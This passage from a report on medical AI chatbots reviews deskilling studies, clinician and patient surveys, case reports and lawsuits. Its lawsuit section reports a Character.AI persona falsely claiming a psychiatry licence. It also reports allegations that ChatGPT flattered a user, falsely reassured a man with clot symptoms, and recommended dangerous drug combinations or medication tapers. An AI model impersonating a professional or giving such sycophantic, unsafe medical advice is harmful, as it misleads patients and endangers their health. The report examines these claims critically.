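The first score of 9.6 mainly measures how well ChatGPT answers exam questions, so the drop to 6.2 is not evidence of forgetting. The scores of students who used Google dropped just as far. The differences between the groups in the second quiz could be due to chance, and Kalam and colleagues calculate that the trial had only a 43% chance of detecting a difference of the size they saw. The trial found no sign of harm, but it could have missed a moderate effect. It also tested whether students remembered ten answers, which is weak evidence of whether they could work out a diagnosis.

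*Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Versus Traditional Learning and Long-Term Knowledge Retention* (Padmavathi, Murugan and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods among second-year students in India. The students spent an hour learning about one family of antibiotics from textbooks and, at least a month later, an hour learning about another with ChatGPT, Gemini or NotebookLM. A month after each session, they took a written test without help. They averaged 15.5 out of 30 on the drugs they had studied with AI and 7.8 on those they had studied from textbooks.

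The gap is so large that something other than the AI probably contributed to it. The two tests covered different drugs, and every student did the AI session second. By then they had taken the whole series of tests once and knew what to revise for. The researchers had also taught them to ask the models for detailed explanations and follow up on the answers, which is a good way to study but may not be how students use a chatbot just before an exam. In the discussion groups, the students who seemed to let the model think for them were those who described passively accepting its answers. Padmavathi and colleagues say the study does not establish that AI caused the improvement.

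Other studies measure something closer to clinical skill. *A comparative evaluation of ChatGPT-assisted and traditional methods of teaching diagnostic assessments* reports a randomized study in which students whose teaching included ChatGPT did better on the Mini-CEX, an exam in which a supervisor watches the student with a patient. The review *AI-supported case-based learning in medical education* describes Mexican students who practised diagnostic conversations with a simulation built on GPT-4o. Their scores rose from 50.0 to 86.7, but there was no comparison group, and students usually improve at a task they have just practised. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Medical Education* reports that Sakelaris and colleagues found no measurable difference in exam scores between students who studied with generative AI and those who did not. The students chose whether to use it, so the two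 groups may have differed in other ways.

These results lean towards a benefit, but most come from studies that used a model as a tutor. The worry about never-skilling is about a resident who has a real patient, a full list of tasks and a chatbot that will write the differential diagnosis in seconds. Participants in the tutoring studies were not working a shift. The fall in red alerts at Penda came from real work, but the researchers there did not test the clinicians with the tool switched off.

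### Software engineers and puzzle solvers

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a randomized trial in which 52 mostly junior software engineers wrote two small programs with a code library they had never used. Half could ask an AI assistant that was able to produce the correct code at any point. In a quiz minutes later, the engineers with the assistant averaged 50% and the others 67%. Those with the assistant had finished the programs about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance.

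The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. According to Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026), engineers without the assistant ran into more errors and had to fix them, which probably taught them how. How people used the assistant also seemed to matter. Seven engineers who asked it only about concepts and wrote the code themselves were in the group that averaged 65% or more, while four who let it write everything were in the group that averaged under 40%. The engineers chose how to use the assistant, so the keener ones may simply have asked better questions. Anthropic sells an AI coding assistant, so the opposite result would have been better for its business.

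Some other experiments have also found a loss of skill. In the logic-puzzle study *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who asked a simulated assistant for help did worse once it was removed. The loss depended more on how much they still worked out alone than on how often they asked. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) cites randomized experiments in mathematics and reading in which people who had briefly used AI gave up sooner and did worse unaided immediately afterwards. It also cites an experiment by Karny and colleagues that found neither a loss nor a lasting gain.

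*Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) reports that deskilling seems to be starting in medicine and computer science. The engineers' trial only weakly supports this, because the engineers had no skill with the library to lose. They learned less than they would have without help, which is closer to never-skilling. The researchers tested them within minutes, so the trial doesn't show whether they would have caught up after a month of using the library.

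### Which skills can safely go

Many teachers of medicine think trainees have the most to lose. *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* describes a resident planning treatment for a complex fracture near a joint. In the past, the resident would examine the patient, read the scans and propose a plan, which a senior surgeon would critique. If an AI supplies the classification and the plan, the resident may become good at checking answers without ever learning to produce one. The resident also has few past cases to compare the AI's plan with, unlike an experienced surgeon. *Generative AI in psychiatric education* reports that learners have already been seen turning to AI answers instead of struggling with a complicated case. This is the psychiatrists' impression from teaching, not a measurement, but teachers may well be the first to notice such a change.

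Others point out that medicine has dropped skills before and was right to. *AI as Teammate* (2026) cites Ke and colleagues' example of surgeons who trained after keyhole surgery became standard, never learned to operate without it and do not need to. On this view, never-skilling is a harm only if the skill still matters. Chehade made a similar argument about open surgery from his own experience. Kevin Crowston, an information scientist whom Lenharo quotes, wants people to think about which skills they want to keep and which they are willing to outsource.

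In the earlier worked example, the doctor with the strongest model would have done better by always deferring to it. If real practice matched that example, spending years learning to second-guess the model would make patients worse off.

But the example assumes that somebody has already gathered the facts. The comparison with surgery also fails, because a surgeon doing a keyhole operation still operates, and can see bleeding on the screen without knowing how to do open surgery. A doctor who accepts a wrong diagnosis from a model may not notice for weeks. *Association between generative AI dependence and medical students' clinical reasoning* similarly distinguishes generative AI from older aids such as notes and calculators. Those also save mental effort, but a language model can supply the comparison and the recommendation too, which make up most of a diagnosis.

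So clinicians can probably let a skill lapse if the tool rarely fails in a way that requires it and they can notice failures without it. Open abdominal surgery may be close to meeting both conditions, if Chehade is right about complications. Diagnostic reasoning does not yet meet the second, because clinicians still need it to notice a wrong diagnosis. Eric Poon of Duke Health, whom Tanner also quotes, says of clinicians who have come to depend on technology, "When the AI is not there, everybody is uncomfortable". But clinicians can notice an outage more easily than a wrong answer in good prose.

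### The skills that catch a model's errors

Gathering facts is probably the most important skill for doctors to keep. A polyp detector can mark only what is in view. In another letter about the Polish study, Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov point out that current devices do not alert doctors who have left part of the bowel lining unexposed. A chatbot is similarly limited to what people tell it, as in the Oxford trial. Better models can prompt people for missing facts, but they cannot feel an abdomen or see that a patient is paler than last week.

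Doctors also need to be able to draw up their own differential diagnosis. Anyone with a textbook can check the five conditions on a model's list, but only someone who would have thought of a sixth will notice that it is missing. The orthopaedic resident who can only verify is therefore in a weak position. This also fits the difficulty that Spitzer's radiologists had with lists that put the wrong diagnosis first. A wrong list from a model is a misleading cue, and *Deskilling dilemma* argues that learners who always get cues perform well until the cues are absent or misleading.

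Some knowledge can become less exact without much danger. A doctor who looks up every dose doesn't need to remember that a drug comes in 250 mg tablets, but does need to notice when a dose is ten times too high. Doctors also need a rough sense of how common a disease is and how much a test result should change their minds. People probably acquire this sense by committing to an answer and finding out that it was wrong. The ability to write a discharge letter from scratch, or to recall the eight causes of a rare blood finding, seems much easier to give up.

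The engineers' quiz results give this some support, since the assistant's users had learned least about finding errors. We can only guess whether the same is true of doctors. Unlike a coding tutorial, medical training includes years of supervised practice, and a good supervisor can still ask a resident to explain a diagnosis without the model's help.

### How to measure the loss

Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, points out that companies have detailed records of how people use AI but do not know what those people can do without it. Experiments test unaided ability, but in small groups over short periods. Fan proposes to connect the two by studying people who agree to share their usage records and take independent tests, while varying whether the AI gives them answers, hints, feedback or an evaluation of their own work.

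In medicine, such a study could begin with first-year residents. A hospital would randomly assign some to a model that answers immediately and others to one that first prompts them for their own diagnosis and then criticises it. All residents would take a test without AI assistance at the start, after six months and after a year. Each test would need new cases, and part of it should use actors as patients, so that the residents had to find the facts themselves. Another part would give them a model's answers with planted errors, to measure whether they could still catch mistakes. Graders would not know which model each resident had used.

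Studies need to compare doctors who use the model with doctors who don't. First-year residents improve quickly with or without it, so a resident whose score rose by 10 points might have gained 15 without the model, yet the rise would look like a success in a before-and-after study. Among experienced doctors, the effects of small changes in patients or workload can look like a loss of skill, as may have happened in Poland.

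A hospital would struggle to keep a third group off language models entirely, because any resident can open one on a phone. But researchers could ask for usage records and compare departments that adopted a model early with those that adopted it late. They would need far more people than the 33 students at Georgetown. If scores varied about as much as in the GPT-4 treatment trial, a study would need roughly 140 doctors in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference, and more if it assigned whole departments, rather than individual doctors, to groups.

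The researchers should test everyone again after several weeks of work without the model. If the residents' scores recover quickly, the model mostly changed their habits, and some regular practice without it might be enough. If the scores stay low, the residents lost the skill or never learned it, and would need teaching.

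## Surveys and interviews with clinicians and patients

Wolters Kluwer's *2026 Future Ready Healthcare Survey Report* (2026) found that 77% of US doctors and 70% of nurses worried about losing their skills through over-reliance on AI. Lenharo reported these figures in *Nature* in June 2026 but did not say who had run the survey. Wolters Kluwer sells UpToDate, whose chatbot competes with general models, so it may gain if clinicians distrust those models. The polling firm Ipsos questioned 203 doctors, 152 nurses and 254 patients from online panels over four days in March. With samples this small, the gap between doctors and nurses could be due to chance.

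The question, "How concerned are you about deskilling?", did not specify whose skills were at risk. In a press release, Wolters Kluwer (2026) defined deskilling as growing over-reliance that makes clinicians less able to spot bad recommendations. Patients were almost as concerned as nurses, although they have no clinical skills to lose. The 77% therefore probably reflects worry about the profession more than doctors' fears for themselves.

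For its *Physician AI Sentiment Report* (2026), the American Medical Association asked physicians to rate separately, from 1 to 5, their concern that AI would lead to a loss of skills in themselves, in their colleagues, and in current students and residents. The table counts ratings of 4 or 5 for these questions. Wolters Kluwer gave no answer scale for its own questions.

| Survey | Who answered | Whose skills | Concerned |
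| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wolters Kluwer | 203 doctors | Not specified | 77% |
| Wolters Kluwer | 152 nurses | Not specified | 70% |
| Wolters Kluwer | 254 patients | Not specified | 68% |
| American Medical Association | 1,163 physicians | Their own | 28% |
| American Medical Association | 1,163 physicians | Their colleagues' | 40% |
| American Medical Association | 1,163 physicians | Students' and residents' | 70% |

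Physicians have good reason to worry most about trainees, who may never develop skills they rely on a model to perform ("never-skilling"). Their greater worry about colleagues than about themselves is harder to justify, because most of those colleagues are physicians like them. Some physicians probably underestimate their own risk, although a few careless colleagues are enough to give a physician with many colleagues reason for concern.

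Clinicians' worry about losing skills is not evidence that they have lost any. Doctors see few signs of a loss while the software is working, and they may worry because of a headline. Only 21% of physicians with more than 30 years in practice were concerned about their own skills, compared with 35% of those with less than ten. Yet the Polish colonoscopy study, the main evidence for deskilling, involved very experienced doctors. *The “DeepSeek effect” and the adoption–integration gap of generative artificial intelligence* reports that 86% of Chinese critical care physicians named over-reliance as a concern both before and after DeepSeek's models arrived. These were convenience samples, made up of whoever chose to answer.

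### How often clinicians check

In the Wolters Kluwer survey, 77% of clinicians also said they verify AI outputs, mainly by opening the cited sources or consulting databases such as the company's own UpToDate. But most doctors NBC News interviewed about OpenEvidence said they open the linked sources only after an unexpected result, according to Gizmodo's *Your Doctor Is Most Likely Consulting This Free AI Chatbot*. Both accounts could be accurate, since doctors who check only some answers can truthfully say they verify outputs.

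Checking only the answers that surprise the doctor is fairly efficient. In the earlier worked example with a model that is right 80% of the time, exactly one of the doctor and the model was right in 380 of the 1,000 cases. The model was wrong in 140 of those (37%), but in only 60 of the other 620 (10%). Checking only surprises misses cases where the doctor makes the same mistake as the model, which are more common when the model readily adopts the doctor's views.

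Even before chatbots, clinicians did not always check the information they found. *Assessing How Healthcare Providers Find Information Regarding the Benefits and Harms* describes a survey of 124 US providers, only a third of whom said they critically appraised the evidence they found. Many judged a source by its reputation. Reputation is a reasonably good guide to an edited reference work, but a chatbot can cite a reputable journal for a claim that the cited article does not support.

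The most detailed figures on how staff check AI output concern paperwork. *Trusted but Not Fully Verified* (Stoiacovici, Tănase and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 126 staff at a Romanian hospital in early 2026. Of these, 56 used generative AI, mostly ChatGPT, at least weekly for documents such as referral letters and discharge summaries. These users estimated that they checked 70% of the texts line by line before adding them to the record. Thirty-six of the 56 had found at least one error that could have affected a patient's care.

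The other 20 may have encountered fewer errors, or they may have missed them. People cannot report mistakes they did not notice, so the least careful users can look like the safest in a survey. Stoiacovici and colleagues also found that users with more trust in the tools checked a smaller share of the output (a correlation of −0.31). Trust may make people check less, but checking more also exposes more errors, which could lower trust. Concern about factual errors was about as common among regular users (73%) as among other staff (77%), so it evidently does not stop people from using the tools.

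### Patients who do not go on to see a doctor

The best figures on patients come from KFF (2026), a US health policy organisation, which polled a representative sample of 1,343 adults in February and March. Of those who had asked an AI about their physical health in the past year, 42% had not followed up with a doctor. Of those who had asked about their mental health, 58% had not seen a doctor or other professional.

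These percentages do not show how many people relied on a chatbot when they should have sought care. The most common use was to look up symptoms or general information about a condition, which often requires no appointment. A smaller group, 16% of all adults, had used AI to help decide whether to seek care for a physical problem. Pew Research Center found that 15% use chatbots to decide whether to see a doctor. Bad advice could do these people the most harm, but KFF did not ask what the AI had told them or what they would have done without it.

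Some people who ask an AI about their health might not have seen a doctor anyway. Among KFF's AI users, 19% gave the cost of care as a major reason for asking an AI, and 18% (38% of those under 30) had no regular provider or could not get an appointment. In a Gallup poll that PBS describes, about two in ten had felt ignored or dismissed by a provider. For people like these, the fair comparison for a chatbot is a search engine, as in the Oxford trial, or no advice at all.

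Wolters Kluwer asked more directly about decisions, and none of the independent polls covered here included an equivalent question. In its survey, 26% of patients said they had sought care sooner because of information from an AI, and 10% said they had delayed or avoided care. That suggests more people seek care sooner because of chatbots than delay or avoid it. But the 10% is about 25 people, some of whom may have been right to stay at home. The sample also overrepresented frequent AI users. More than 70% of the patients used AI several times a week, compared with 39% of adults in KFF's poll, which ended less than two weeks earlier.

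People who use AI frequently feel better able to judge its answers. In a second poll of 2,480 adults, KFF (2026) found that 69% of those who used AI for health information at least monthly were confident they could tell true from false, compared with 51% of those who used it less or never. Their confidence may be misplaced, since participants in Shekar's experiments barely distinguished GPT-3's accurate answers from its less accurate ones.

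### What makes clinicians trust an answer

Interviews can reveal the reasons behind survey percentages. In *Do I Trust the AI?* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), eight physicians and six models, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, worked through clinical cases by questioning a simulated patient, then giving a diagnosis and a treatment plan. Eleven other doctors reviewed the results and explained what they valued. They considered a correct diagnosis decisive, and one said that if the diagnosis is wrong, "even the clearest inquiry logic won't help".

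Another 37 doctors then scored the same work on seven criteria and ranked it. Their rankings depended most on whether they found the answer acceptable for real practice, which is close to an overall grade. The logic of the questions came next, slightly ahead of the accuracy of the diagnosis. That small difference could be due to chance, but the doctors evidently cared more about how the answer was reached than the interviews suggest. They also had a reference answer in front of them. Without one, as on a ward, they would probably depend even more on whether the reasoning looked sound.

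The doctors were suspicious of answers that lacked evidence. One objected that a model had suggested tuberculosis without asking about the relevant tests. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified a rare neurological disease that most of the physicians and models missed, but it gave no evidence for the diagnosis, so a doctor could reasonably have rejected the correct answer. Doctors also distrusted textbook advice that didn't fit the patient, such as giving large amounts of fluid to someone whose failing heart could not cope with it. Even so, they ranked Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 slightly above senior specialists overall.

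Dreher, Sauer and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, interviewed 17 trainee general practitioners in Germany between March and June 2026. Most used ChatGPT or the AI features of Amboss, a medical reference work, at least several times a week. Twelve had seen a model invent or contradict facts, and 12 said they compared its answers with guidelines or other standard sources. Only six mentioned checking the sources the AI provided. Nine relied partly on what they already knew, though one said that noticing an error required "a certain amount of knowledge".

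Fourteen of the trainees insisted that the decision remained theirs, but three admitted that an answer had strongly influenced them, or nearly had. Saying that the decision is theirs is a claim about responsibility, and a doctor can take full responsibility for a decision that a chatbot largely made. Several blamed their working conditions. A hospital doctor can call a senior colleague, while a general practitioner often works alone and asks the chatbot instead. Many trainees formed their own view first, then looked for confirmation. One described "a false sense of security" when the chatbot suggested the same idea.

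Some of the trainees had already noticed changes in themselves. One said their memory was getting worse because they could look anything up. Eleven feared a loss of independent or critical thinking, though most of them described it as a risk rather than something that had happened to them. Dreher and colleagues recruited from a training programme, and 17 of the 48 trainees they contacted took part. All 17 used AI, so the study doesn't include the views of doctors who avoid it.

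There is little evidence on how clinicians' standards change with use. *Implementation Evaluation of an AI Scribing Tool in the Ambulatory Setting* describes interviews with physicians who use software that writes notes from recorded visits. Most said they trusted the notes but verified them, and some admitted trusting them more than they should. One assumed that notes of visits in languages they did not speak were accurate. Another said that with experience they had come to trust the tool more but also to understand its limits better, and that they had changed how they wrote notes to compensate.

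In *Exploring the Role of AI in Managing Treatment Recommendations for Lymphedema*, 33 resident doctors reported more trust in ChatGPT's answers than 24 board-certified physicians did. The residents may become more critical as they gain experience, or their generation may stay more trusting. Following the same doctors over time would be a much better way to find out than comparing junior and senior doctors.

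Surveys can also make clinicians sound more distrustful than they are. Wyanoke Group's *New Study Finds AI Adoption Accelerating Among Health Care Providers* (2026) describes a survey by Healio, a medical media company, in which 81% of more than 600 US health professionals had "moderate to low or very low" trust in AI. That figure groups moderate trust with low trust, though moderate trust may be appropriate for a tool that is usually right.

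### What patients think of a doctor who uses AI

Participants in Reis and colleagues' experiments thought less of a physician's advice if AI was involved. By contrast, *Patients' perception towards large language models in otorhinolaryngology, head and neck surgery* reports that patients at an ear, nose and throat clinic did not have meaningfully less confidence in physicians described as using a language model for support, though they had little confidence in recommendations from a model alone. These patients may have been more accepting of physicians' use of AI because they were already in a doctor's care, whereas Reis's participants were judging text from a stranger.

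Kikuchi (2026), in *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare*, reports that 72% of US adults consider it extremely or very important that a provider tells them about using AI in their care. Doctors who keep quiet about using AI take a risk, because patients who find out later might resent the secrecy more than the AI itself.

The answers also depend on who takes part. A Pew poll found that most Americans have qualms about AI in diagnosis and treatment (CBS News, *Americans wary of AI in healthcare for diagnoses and insurance claims*, 2026). Pew used a nationally representative panel of randomly selected people (Pasquini, *Methodology*, 2026). In Wolters Kluwer's online panel, by contrast, 48% of patients were "totally comfortable" with AI making a diagnosis and recommending treatment entirely on its own.

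Colleagues may judge a clinician's use of AI more harshly than patients do, based on how physicians in Shekar's study rated answers they knew came from GPT-3. But those physicians were rating texts, and they might be kinder to a respected colleague who had checked the AI's answer.

### When a patient arrives with a chatbot's diagnosis

Physicians and patients give very different accounts of how often patients bring up AI with their doctors. In the Wolters Kluwer survey, 42% of patients said they frequently or very frequently bring AI-generated information to appointments. That cannot be true of Americans in general, because only 32% of adults in KFF's poll had asked an AI about their health in the past year. In the American Medical Association's survey, 29% of physicians said no patient had ever told them about using AI, and only 8% said most of their patients had, though 30% thought most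 were probably using it.

A patient who doesn't mention consulting a chatbot may be harder to help than one who brings a printout of its answer. If a chatbot has convinced someone that their chest pain is acid reflux, they may stress the heartburn and leave out the breathlessness, and the doctor has no reason to suspect that the account is slanted. When a patient does mention a chatbot's wrong answer, Columbia DBMI says the doctor has to both find out what is going on and talk the patient out of a diagnosis they already believe. One of the German trainees similarly said that patients arrive with uncertainty that doctors then have to endure.

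Most clinicians say they engage with the information patients bring them. In the Wolters Kluwer survey, 56% said they review it and explain how it compares with their own sources, and another 31% said they make it part of the discussion. Only 3% said they try to steer the conversation away from it. Slightly under 60% of patients said their clinician had openly engaged with what they brought. Either group may be misremembering or describing itself too favorably, and only recordings of consultations could show which.

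In the American Medical Association's survey, 70% of physicians thought that patients' use of general chatbots for health information was positive or made no difference. But 49% would never or rarely want patients to have AI interpret pathology results, and 46% said the same of scans. Patients often want help with this kind of information. Among AI users in KFF's survey, 28% said a major reason for asking was that they received test results before they could discuss them with a provider.

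## Case reports, complaints and lawsuits

KFF's poll counted people who asked an AI about their health and did not see a doctor, but nobody tracked what happened to them afterward. Case reports describe what happened to individual patients. The most useful ones reproduce the conversation with the chatbot, so readers can compare the answer with the question.

### The man who replaced his table salt

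The best-known case has no such record. *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes a 60-year-old man who came to an emergency department because he thought his neighbour was poisoning him. He had no history of mental illness. Over the next day he became more paranoid, began to hallucinate and tried to escape, so the doctors placed him on an involuntary psychiatric hold. His bromide level was more than 200 times the top of the normal range.

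Bromide poisoning is rare now, but it may have accounted for up to 8% of psychiatric admissions in the early 20th century, when many over-the-counter medicines contained bromide. Once the man was better, he explained that he had read about the harms of table salt (sodium chloride) and noticed that all the advice was about cutting down on sodium. He had studied nutrition in college, and decided to experiment on himself by cutting out chloride instead. After consulting ChatGPT, he bought sodium bromide online and used it in place of salt for three months.

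Nobody knows what ChatGPT told the man, because his doctors never saw the conversation. They inferred from the dates alone that he used version 3.5 or 4.0. He remembered reading that bromide can replace chloride, but Eichenberger and colleagues think the answer was probably about other uses, such as cleaning. He may never have told ChatGPT he was asking about food. He also gave his account from memory, soon after a psychotic episode.

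The doctors themselves asked ChatGPT 3.5 what could replace chloride, and its answer included bromide. The answer included a note that context mattered, but no specific health warning and no question about why they wanted to know, which they would expect a medical professional to ask. ChatGPT could well have given the man a similar answer, but that would not amount to recommending bromide as a seasoning. He also had his plan before he used ChatGPT.

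OpenAI responded by pointing to its terms of service, according to Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT*. It also said it was working to reduce such risks and training its products to prompt users to seek professional advice, according to Live Science's *Diagnostic dilemma*.

### Two emergencies

Saenger, Hunger and colleagues (2024), in *Delayed diagnosis of a transient ischemic attack caused by ChatGPT*, had access to the patient's conversation with ChatGPT. The patient, a 63-year-old man in Switzerland, began having spells of double vision after catheter ablation, a procedure to correct an irregular heartbeat. The doctor who did the procedure told him this was a harmless after-effect, and that he should see a general practitioner or go to the emergency department if it came back. When it did, he asked ChatGPT 3.5, "Is it possible to have visual disturbance after catheter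 ablation?"

ChatGPT answered that it was possible and listed medication, changes in blood pressure and nerve stimulation as causes. It told him to inform his doctor, but said the problem usually went away by itself. The man had already thought of a stroke and hoped for a milder explanation that would let him avoid a trip to hospital. He stayed at home. About 24 hours later he had a third episode and called an ambulance. He had had a transient ischaemic attack, a brief interruption of the brain's blood supply that can precede a stroke. He left hospital after two days with no lasting symptoms.

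The report's title attributes the delay to ChatGPT, which is more than the evidence supports. The patient's doctor had told him to seek care if the symptoms returned, and ChatGPT had told him to inform his doctor, but he did neither. The quality of the writing still seems to have mattered, since he called the doctor's explanation "partly incomprehensible" and ChatGPT's a "valuable, precise and understandable risk assessment". The wording of his question mattered too. When Saenger and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether the same symptoms could be a stroke, it advised them not to delay seeking care.

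Ikeda, Oyamada and Hayashi (2026), in *Overcoming Normalcy Bias in Acute Myocardial Infarction*, describe a man in Japan who had chest discomfort, toothache and a cold sweat. He blamed his teeth or tiredness and hesitated to seek help. He typed his symptoms into an unnamed chatbot without suggesting a cause. The answer was to contact emergency services immediately, and he got the same answer when he asked again. He had his family call 11 minutes after the symptoms began. Doctors found a coronary artery that was 99% blocked and opened it. Ikeda and colleagues credit the blunt instruction, and think a list of possible diagnoses would have been less likely to make him act. He might have called soon anyway, since the pain was not going away.

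### A diagnosis after almost 30 years

*LLM-supported self-diagnosis and self-treatment of familial Mediterranean fever* (Pauz, Kremer and colleagues, 2026) describes a 34-year-old man, born in Egypt, whose attacks of fever and severe abdominal pain began in early childhood. By adulthood they came every two to three weeks. Doctors had examined his bowel, bladder and prostate without finding an explanation.

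In June 2025 he described the attacks to DeepSeek-R1. Its first reply was a broad list, mostly of urinary, infectious and digestive diseases. Familial Mediterranean fever, an inherited inflammatory disease, was among several less prominent suggestions. He then told it that his scans and endoscopies had been normal and that his blood showed strong inflammation during attacks. When he added that each attack ended completely after about four days, DeepSeek put familial Mediterranean fever first.

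DeepSeek repeatedly told him to see a specialist, but its language became more confident as the conversation went on, and it suggested doses of colchicine, a drug for the disease. He arranged a genetic test in Egypt, which found two disease-causing variants, then bought colchicine at a pharmacy there and started taking it without medical supervision. The attacks stopped for the first time since childhood. His liver enzymes also rose, a possible sign of liver damage, so he had to pause the drug and restart at half the dose. Specialists in Hamburg later confirmed the diagnosis.

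DeepSeek may have succeeded partly because the man gave it his whole story in one conversation, while his doctors had each concentrated on part of it. Participants in the Oxford trial often left out symptoms that mattered, but they had only read about an illness, whereas this man had lived with his for decades. A single success is little evidence of accuracy. Pauz and colleagues cite two comparisons that included cases of this disease, in which models got 30% to 65% right and physicians 70% to 90%.

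NEJM AI Grand Rounds' *Partners in Diagnosis* (2024) features Courtney Hofmann, who took her son to 17 doctors over three years before ChatGPT helped her identify tethered cord syndrome, a disorder of the spinal cord. A neurosurgeon confirmed the diagnosis and treated him.

At first, neither the Swiss patient nor the man with the fevers followed the advice to see a doctor. Pauz and colleagues suspect that such advice offers little protection when it comes with a confident diagnosis and instructions people can carry out themselves.

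### A chatbot with a licence number

Some chatbots have claimed to be doctors. Character.AI lets users create fictional characters for others to talk to. In May 2026, Pennsylvania sued the company, alleging that some of these characters practised medicine unlawfully. According to WHYY's *Pennsylvania sues AI company*, an investigator from the state's licensing agency opened an account, searched for "psychiatry" and found many characters. One, called Emilie, was described as "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient" (Michigan Public, 2026).

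The investigator mentioned sadness, emptiness and fatigue. The chatbot, Emilie, allegedly brought up depression, offered to book an assessment, and claimed to have a Pennsylvania licence, giving a number that the state describes as invalid (Law Commentary's *Pennsylvania Sues Character.AI, Alleging Chatbot Posed as Licensed Healthcare Professional*). When the investigator asked whether it could assess him for antidepressants, it answered, "Well technically, I could. It's within my remit as a Doctor" (quoted in Engadget's *Pennsylvania is suing Character.AI over chatbots that pretend to be licensed doctors*).

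Pennsylvania wants the court to order the company to stop. Character.AI declined to comment on the suit but said that the characters its users create are fictional, that every chat carries a prominent disclaimer, and that it warns people not to rely on characters for professional advice.

If the transcript is accurate, it is good evidence of what Emilie would tell a user. It does not show that a patient was harmed, because the only person in it was an investigator. The state counted about 45,500 interactions with Emilie by April 2026, but that count includes people who knew they were playing a game. A disclaimer at the top of a chat is weaker protection when the character then contradicts it by giving a licence number. According to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Sued by Pennsylvania for Unlawful Medical Practice* (2026), Texas has investigated Character.AI over characters that pose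 as mental health professionals, and Kentucky has sued the company over harm to minors.

### Patients and families against OpenAI

The other suits concern ChatGPT. They all date from May 2026 or later, and the reports of them describe allegations rather than rulings.

Scott Winters, a former pastor in Florida, sued OpenAI in July 2026, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims*. He says he spent months in 2025 asking ChatGPT, then running on GPT-4o, about worsening symptoms. The Next Web's *OpenAI sued over ChatGPT’s ‘dangerous’ medical advice* quotes some of the alleged replies. When he described tenderness in his groin, which can be a sign of a blood clot in the leg, ChatGPT allegedly called it "not something dangerous". It allegedly urged him to stay in his recliner, although sitting still for long periods makes clots more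 likely, and praised his staying at home as "a form of worship". Hours after one such exchange, he had a massive pulmonary embolism, with clots in both lungs.

The accounts differ on how much the advice contributed to his embolism. The Next Web reports that doctors thought his immobility had probably made it worse, while FindLaw reports an allegation that one doctor said the immobility caused it. His lawyers chose which messages to quote from months of conversation. The unquoted messages could include warnings, like the one the Swiss patient ignored, or more reassurance.

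OpenAI replied that ChatGPT "is not a doctor" and should never replace medical care. Winters wants damages and a halt to ChatGPT Health until independent auditors find it safe. That service did not exist when he fell ill, and OpenAI has since retired GPT-4o, so his experience is only indirect evidence about what patients use today.

The Next Web cites a description of this as the first known suit over a general-purpose chatbot's medical advice, but an earlier one may also qualify, depending on what counts as medical advice. In May, the family of Samuel Nelson, a 19-year-old student who died of an overdose, sued OpenAI. They allege that ChatGPT "actively recommended" mixing Xanax, a sedative, with kratom, a plant-based drug, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* (2026). OpenAI called the situation heartbreaking. Ars Technica's *Will I be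 OK?* (2026) gives an unusually clear example of overtrust. When Nelson's mother questioned ChatGPT's reliability, he allegedly told her that it had access to everything on the internet, so it "had to be right".

In a later suit, the parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for her to taper off the anti-seizure medicine that was keeping her alive (Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*). Like Winters, they accuse OpenAI of practising medicine without a licence.

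### The states' suits

States are relying mainly on consumer protection law, which generally requires them to show that a company misled the public. This is easier than showing that a particular answer injured a particular patient. A state could therefore win without a court deciding whether ChatGPT's medical advice had harmed anyone.

On 1 June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) lists dangerous medical advice among the allegations, along with help in planning killings and instructions to children considering suicide. The complaint by the Florida Attorney General (2026) also alleges that OpenAI's social media posts promoted ChatGPT for managing users' healthcare without disclosing that it makes mistakes. It quotes chief executive Sam Altman's description of GPT-5 as a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket". This marketing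 bears directly on OpenAI's defence in the Winters case, because a warning that ChatGPT is not a doctor is a weaker defence if the company's advertising suggests the opposite. To show that chatbots are unreliable, the complaint cites a study that found errors in about 45% of answers about world events, which is poor evidence about medical answers.

Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October, each in its own courts: Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. According to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), they argue that OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable to win users' trust, then abused that trust, in part by giving dangerous medical advice. OpenAI answered that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections", that no system can be perfect, and that it wants to work with states on rules for the whole industry. Its statement addresses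 children's safety but not the allegation about medical advice.

In November, California accused OpenAI of making deceptive safety claims (Scripps News, *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit*, 2026), and Oregon sued the company over child safety (Campbell, *Oregon is the latest state to sue OpenAI over child safety*, 2026). As of early December, the October suits were less than two months old.

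### Hazard lists

ECRI, a non-profit patient safety organisation in the United States, ranks the ten greatest health technology hazards every year. It put the misuse of AI chatbots first for 2026, partly because the chatbots give "expert-sounding" answers (ECRI, *Misuse of AI chatbots tops annual list of health technology hazards*). Today's Medical Developments' *Chatbot caution* lists some of the errors behind the ranking, including wrong diagnoses, unnecessary tests and invented body parts.

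ECRI chooses its topics using incident investigations, reporting databases and its own device tests, according to ECRI's *Examining the greatest health technology threats of 2026*. Blum's *Misuse of AI chatbots in health care* also lists surveys of ECRI's members and literature reviews. The ranking is therefore a judgement about what hospitals should deal with first, not a count of injuries. It does not show that chatbots hurt more people than falsified medical products, which came third. ECRI tested only general chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, and left out ChatGPT Health and OpenEvidence, according to the Betsy Lehman Center's *AI chatbots top ECRI’s list of health technology hazards for 2026*.

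### Why nobody can work out a rate

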